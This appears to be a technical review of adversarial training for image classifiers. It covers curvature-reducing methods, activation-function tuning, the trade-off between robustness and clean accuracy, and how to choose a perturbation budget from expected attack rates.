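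The table shows results for a large vision transformer trained with PGD, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. Weight averaging means using a running average of the weights to make predictions. Training times and memory use are from CIFAR-10 runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per image | Memory per chip |
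|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.4%, 60.8% | 75.4%, 44.1% | 1.00 | 5.0 GB |
| Weight averaging | 88.0%, 61.7% | 75.2%, 44.3% | 1.25 | 5.6 GB |
| AWP | 88.5%, 62.4% | 74.5%, 44.0% | 1.49 | 6.8 GB |
| Trace penalty | 87.0%, 61.7% | 75.8%, 48.8% | 1.06 | 5.0 GB |

In Zifan Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and the trace penalty raised it by 0.9. They count differences on this dataset as significant only from about one point. They had added a million generated images to the training set, which probably left little overfitting to remove. AWP took 49% longer per image, far more than one extra pass would add to a ten-step attack, so it is worth timing on one's own hardware.

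The trace penalty's gain on ImageNet is much larger, at 4.7 points, and clean accuracy did not fall. TRADES raised robust accuracy from 40.9% to 48.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 70.1%.

Flatness may not fully explain the trace penalty's gain. AWP is also designed to find flat regions, yet it gave no improvement on ImageNet with PGD training. Either AWP needed different settings there, or the trace penalty helped in another way, perhaps by keeping the features small. Tuning may also explain a little of the gain, because Zifan Wang and colleagues chose the shared settings using plain TRADES, then tried several settings of each added method and reported the best.

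### Changing the activation function

The choice of activation function affects curvature before training starts. Yu and colleagues varied the largest second derivative of the activation function, max |σ″|, which measures how sharply the function bends. One of their three families is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

Its second derivative peaks at α/2 when x = 0, so α = 14 gives a peak of 7. As α grows, the function approaches ReLU, which bends infinitely sharply at zero. The second derivatives of the other two families peak at α/4 and α.

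They trained networks at values of α up to 50 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when max |σ″| was between 4 and 10, and it fell outside that range. Below about 15, the three families gave nearly the same curve. The range was similar for a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for three adversarial training methods. The table compares activation functions for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all trained with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with data augmentation.

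| Activation function | max \|σ″\| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish (α = 1) | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Tuned function (α = 14) | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The tuned function beats ReLU by 3.4 points under attack and 2.0 points on clean images. It adds no forward or backward passes, though its exponentials take longer to compute than ReLU. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the limits of 4 and 10 are approximate. Peak curvature cannot be the only relevant property, since ELU's is slightly higher than GELU's but ELU is 8.6 points less robust.

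The proposed mechanism is weaker than the accuracy results. Yu and colleagues argue that both extremes sharpen the loss in the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and loss ½(f − y)², consider the weight from an input x to a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is w. The loss has the second derivative

(wσ′x)² + (f − y)wσ″x²

With w = x = 1, σ′ = 0.5 and σ″ = 7, the curvature is 0.32 for an error of 0.01 and 2.35 for an error of 0.3. The activation's second derivative, σ″, therefore matters mainly when the network makes sizeable errors, as it does in adversarial training.

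However, they measured the Hessian only on networks trained without attacks, where errors on the training images are usually small. Their diagonal measure was lowest between 4 and 10 there too, but the formula gives little reason to attribute that to σ″. These measurements also don't show that the robust networks had flatter minima. Smooth activations may also help by giving the attack better gradients during training, an explanation that Yu and colleagues attribute to earlier work.

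### Choosing a method

A well-tuned baseline with early stopping on held-out images is the place to start. If robust accuracy rises and then falls during training, early stopping may provide most of the gain of a flattening method without extra computation.

If training makes no progress, or the network predicts the same class for every image, the attack is probably too strong for the early epochs. Budget warm-up is the simplest remedy and adds no computation. P-SAT is a reasonable next step. H-SAT is harder to justify because it takes longer and its eigenvalue estimate is doubtful.

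When training works but the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy stays large, the trace penalty is worth trying first because it adds little compute, especially on a large transformer. If it fails, AWP is worth the extra time, and a small radius is a good starting point. Adding training images may help as much as either method, since it brought the largest gain in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

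Changing the activation function makes most sense for a network trained from scratch, because replacing it in a pretrained network changes the function the network computes and may waste some of the pretraining. A max |σ″| near 7 is a sensible first choice, with ReLU or GELU as the control and at least three random seeds for each activation.

It is best to test one method at a time. Two methods that both work by limiting overfitting may add little to each other.

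### Checking that lower curvature caused the gain

All these methods change more than curvature, so a gain in robust accuracy does not by itself show that lower curvature caused it. Ruling out each alternative explanation requires a separate control run.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Less overfitting | Compare the best epochs, chosen on held-out images, as well as the last ones |
| General regularisation | Tune the baseline's weight decay and label smoothing. For AWP, also try random weight changes of the same length. For the trace penalty, try penalising only the length of the features |
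| More computation | Give the baseline the same total time, for example with more attack steps or more epochs |
| Ensembling | Combine the same number of baseline models, or average the baseline's weights in the same way |
| An easier attack during training | For a curriculum, compare with a simple budget warm-up that has the same average budget |

The next step is to check whether the curvature of the adversarial loss fell after accounting for changes in weight size and prediction confidence.

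Comparing a single pair of networks can't show that lower curvature causes robustness, since both could result from something else. A stronger test varies the method's strength, such as ρ in AWP or τ in the trace penalty, and trains several seeds at each value. If lower curvature is the cause, robust accuracy should improve as curvature falls, at least until the penalty starts to interfere with learning, and networks that reach the same curvature by different methods should be about equally robust. If the controls reach the same robust accuracy while their curvature stays high, something other than lower curvature produced the gain.

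## Weighing robustness against accuracy

An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on clean images than a normally trained network of the same design. Researchers disagree about whether this drop in accuracy is unavoidable given the data, or whether more data, larger networks or better training could remove it.

### Natural error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, splits a model's robust error into two parts:

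robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but would get wrong after some change within the budget. The sum is exact because a change of zero is within the budget, so every natural error is also a robust error.

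In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks on four image data sets and attacked the networks with ten-step PGD. The table breaks down the errors of their ordinary networks and of those trained with TRADES at β = 6. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Data set and L∞ budget | Ordinary training, natural + boundary | TRADES, natural + boundary |
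|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.5% + 13.5% | 0.4% + 0.9% |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 4.2% + 93.2% | 8.2% + 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 6.2% + 93.8% | 15.5% + 35.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 6.5% + 85.6% | 11.1% + 6.8% |

TRADES raised natural error on three data sets but lowered both natural and boundary error on MNIST, so decomposing robust error into the two does not by itself imply a trade-off. But natural error can rise faster as robustness increases. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a natural error of 7.7% and a boundary error of 12.4%. Compared with ordinary training, boundary error was 73 points lower and natural error 1.2 points higher. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered boundary error by only another 5.6 points and raised natural error by 3.4.

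### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which robustness unavoidably comes with a loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each have variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero toward y.

If there are 100 weak features with mean 0.3y, the sign of a single one matches the label only 62% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right with probability Φ(3), or about 99.9%. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by up to 0.6 against the label, which changes the mean of the average to −0.3y and makes its sign right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which keeps its sign, so a classifier that relies on it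 is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

| Budget | Accuracy from the weak features | Accuracy from the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this distribution when the attack budget is 0.6 or more. Robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 1% error must therefore follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. An attacker who reverses the weak features creates the same kind of conflict in 95% of cases, but now the strong feature is right.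 The classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, which is 19% of all cases. More training data would not help, because the limit holds even if the distribution is known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training gave them none. An ordinary classifier trained only on the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial examples. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only in linear models on an easy data set.

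### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes do not overlap the way these artificial ones do. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, after they removed three duplicate or noisy examples out of 73,257.

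If images from different classes are always at least twice the attack's perturbation budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.181 from every image of another class, so the attack cannot change this classifier's prediction.

The proof requires this distance between all possible images of the classes, and a finite sample is weak evidence of that. Suppose someone draws 50,000 points from the example with 100 weak features. Two points from opposite classes can be within 1.2 of each other only if they differ by less than 1.2 in every weak feature, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. The sample would almost certainly pass the separation test for a budget of 0.6, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new points. Yang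 and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not cover the full distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. It was therefore accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The large gaps suggest robust overfitting, so early stopping might have provided some of the same gain.

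### More data and larger models

Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2020 that a shortage of data can cause the loss of accuracy even when a perfect model exists. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples, but these can make the model less accurate when the data set is small. Suppose a linear model uses the features a and b to predict the target 2a, but both features are always zero in the training data. Training that selects the smallest weights fitting the data sets both weights to zero. If a has variance 1, b has variance 10, and the two are uncorrelated with mean zero, the mean squared error on new data is 4. Adding the example a = b = 1, with the correct target 2, changes the weights to 1 and 1 and raises the error to 11. A second example with a = 1, b = 0 and target 2 would fix the weights at 2 and 0 and remove the error.

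Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary model to label extra images for robust training. When Yang and colleagues tried it without extra images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 85.5%, even with dropout, compared with about 94% for ordinary training. The method therefore seems to depend on the extra images.

Nakkiran instead blamed models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise his result for linear classifiers on a particular problem as

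robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, a clean error of 1% would imply a robust error of at least 90%.

A richer model can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that limits simpler ones. Suppose 101 features are each +1 or −1 and agree with the label 65% of the time. Their average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.5 reduces this to about 2%. A linear classifier that uses only one feature is right 65% of the time with or without the attack, so linear models face a sharp trade-off here. A model that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 and then takes a majority vote is right 99.9% of the time in both cases, because the attack can't change any feature's sign.

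Larger networks improve both clean accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a wide ResNet had 87.49% and 50.96%.

Scaling up both the network and its training data greatly improves clean and robust accuracy. The model with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also has 93.6% clean accuracy. It builds on a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024). Much of the accuracy loss in small networks is therefore not inherent to the data, though this model is still about 6 points behind the best undefended model on clean images.

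Restricting which weights may change has not removed the trade-off. Wang and colleagues expected sparse fine-tuning, which leaves most pretrained weights unchanged, to help preserve clean accuracy, but their method still ended 2.5 points below full training on clean images. When they set to zero the 5% of a robust transformer's weights with the largest adversarial gradients, robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the same weights evidently matter for both.

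### How far an ideal robust classifier must move

Morris, Murray and Stinson asked how much accuracy a robust classifier must give up when nothing limits its complexity. For two classes, they compared the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more probable class. The distance between the two decision boundaries is at most a constant times √ε if the class densities cross cleanly, and at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

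A one-dimensional example shows why robustness can reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Suppose two classes have densities, weighted by class frequency, of 1 − x and 1 + 2x near x = 0. The Bayes classifier switches class at 0. For perturbations of up to ε, the best robust threshold t makes the first density at t − ε equal to the second at t + ε, so t = −ε/3. At ε = 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.033 and clean error rises by ε²/6, or about 0.17 percentage points.

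An earlier bound grew as ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the budget and d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, halving the budget lowers that bound by about 0.02%, compared with 29% and 50% for the new bounds.

The constants still grow with the number of coordinates, and the result for finite data requires at least ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this means more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ images. The theorem also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, since even the best robust classifier fails on points too close to its decision boundary. Morris and colleagues give a reason to think that the loss of accuracy isn't inherent at small perturbation budgets, but they don't estimate what a real network could achieve.

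### Difficult training images

Other explanations concern images near the decision boundary. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks make hard images disproportionately harder. In a logistic model, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If an attack lowers an image's margin by 0.4, 1 − p rises from 0.38 to 0.48 for an image with margin 0.5, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 for one with margin 3.

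On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that networks began to fit the 10,000 hardest images after the learning rate cut, just as robust test accuracy started to fall. Both effects grew with the perturbation budget. They conclude that the network memorises the labels of these images. Memorisation explains robust overfitting better than it explains lost clean accuracy, because the fall they observed was in robust accuracy.

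Wang and Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks changed the class scores less than unsuccessful ones did. They infer that the network has learned the images it misclassifies under attack too well and treats informative changes as noise. A simpler explanation is that images near the boundary need only a small change to be misclassified. An image with a score gap of 0.5 is misclassified after a change of 0.6, while one with a gap of 5 is still classified correctly after a change of 3.

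*Robust Alignment* reports a more direct test, in which Wang, Ye and colleagues weakened or removed the attack only on correctly classified training images that an attacker could flip with a tenth of the budget (0.8/255). Robust accuracy hardly changed, but weakening the attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Some of the lost clean accuracy therefore comes from attacking images that the network is unlikely to learn to classify robustly anyway. The practical gain is modest so far. Their full method, which also adds a consistency penalty, raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%.

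### The size of the trade-off now

The most useful recent comparisons use the same network architecture for every method. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with PreActResNet-18, taken from Wang and Liu (2025) and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026). ReBAT, from 2023, is based on viewing training as a contest between the network and the attacker, and is designed to keep the two in balance. The two papers' own methods, RPAT++ and RAAT#, build on ReBAT.

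| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MMA, which adapts the budget to each image | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11% | 50.09% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, stronger training attack | 77.57% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| RPAT++, stronger training attack | 79.25% | 51.25% |
| RAAT# | 82.76% | 51.65% |

The stronger training attack uses a larger perturbation budget, such as 10/255, after the first cut in the learning rate. At the best epoch, it lowered ReBAT's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. At the final epoch, the loss was 3.2 points and the gain was 0.4. Past a certain strength, then, a stronger training attack adds almost no robustness on this network.

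The newest methods slightly improve accuracy both on clean images and under attack, but their ranking is uncertain. *Robust Alignment* lists RPAT at 82.27% on clean images and 50.75% under attack, whereas Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT++. RAAT# exceeds the higher figures by 0.1 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack. All of these networks remain about 10 points or more below the 94.9% clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained.

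### What ties the trade-off to curvature

The best evidence for a link between input curvature and clean accuracy comes from changing the curvature directly. CURE's curvature penalty lowered the clean accuracy of that ResNet-18 by 13.7 points, nearly as much as the 15.5 points lost with adversarial training. But CURE may also work by reducing the slope of the loss, so curvature may not be the cause.

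Yang and colleagues measured how fast the outputs of their CIFAR-10 networks change within the perturbation budget, a quantity related to the slope. The ordinary network had a value of 426, and the PGD-trained network, which was less accurate on clean images, had a value of 26. Among the robust networks, lower values did not consistently go with lower accuracy. TRADES with β = 6 had a value of 13 but was more accurate on clean images than PGD training (84.5% compared with 83.5%). Across the ten training methods, the rank correlation between this value and clean accuracy is only about 0.2. Without ordinary training and LLR, the two most accurate methods, it is about −0.5, so the smoother networks among the remaining eight tended to be more accurate.

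Wang and Liu link their method to low input curvature through a proof about an ideal solution. They did not measure the curvature of their trained networks, so the accuracy gains could have another cause.

The evidence linking the weight Hessian to clean accuracy is only correlational. Liu and colleagues found larger eigenvalues at larger perturbation budgets, but larger budgets also reduce clean accuracy, so the budget could cause both. Two interventions suggest that improving robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. Zifan Wang and colleagues' trace penalty raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 points without lowering clean accuracy, and Yu and colleagues' tuned activation function improved both. Neither study isolated the effect of curvature. A better test would fix the budget, vary only the strength of a curvature penalty and record clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the spectrum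 of each trained network.

The "curvature flow" that Morris and colleagues mention refers to the shape of the decision boundary in input space. As the adversarial budget grows, the ideal robust boundary shifts in a way that depends on its curvature. A network's boundary can curve sharply even when the Hessian of its loss is small, so this result isn't evidence about either Hessian spectrum.

### Choosing a budget for a given use

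A budget should reflect the largest change that a real attacker could make without changing the correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application. Once the owner has settled on a norm and a budget, the choice between models depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, then

expected error = natural error + q × boundary error

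Yang and colleagues point out that most real systems are rarely attacked. For example, nearly all the street signs a self-driving car passes are ordinary. The table applies the formula to three of their CIFAR-10 networks. In their experiments, the local linearity regulariser (LLR) gave less robustness than TRADES but higher clean accuracy.

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary training | LLR | TRADES, β = 6 |
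|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 51.4% |

Ordinary training has the lowest expected error up to an attack rate of 9.7%, LLR from there to 20.8%, and TRADES above that. These thresholds come from a ten-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack would change them. On Restricted ImageNet, where the budget is much smaller, TRADES with β = 1 already has a lower expected error than ordinary training at an attack rate of 1.6%. On MNIST, TRADES with β = 6 does best even without attacks.

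The same calculation helps choose the training budget. ReBAT's stronger training attack lowers expected error only if more than 96% of inputs are attacks. Wang and Liu summarise the trade-off by averaging clean and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that 50% of inputs are attacks. Few applications are likely to face that many, so the resulting ranking of methods may not suit a particular use.

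The attacker's budget matters as much as the attack rate. In the example with one strong and 100 weak features, if the attacker's budget is 0.6, the strong feature is the better choice when the attack rate is above 4.9%. At a budget of 0.2 the threshold is 31%, and at 0.1 the weak features are better at every attack rate. Preparing for a budget that no attacker has would therefore raise the error for no benefit.

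Mistakes under attack may also do more damage than ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks and each resulting mistake does 20 times as much damage. The best choice of network is then the same as if all mistakes did equal damage and the attack rate were 0.2/(0.99 + 0.2), or about 17%. LLR would be the best of the three CIFAR-10 networks in this case, whereas ordinary training was the best at a 1% attack rate with equal damage.

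The formula assumes that attacks target images at random. An attacker who can choose among many images needs to succeed on only one. TRADES resists attacks on 48.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but if success on each image is independent, an attacker who tries ten images has a 99.9% chance of fooling it at least once. If a single success could cause serious harm, none of these networks is safe to use without other protection.
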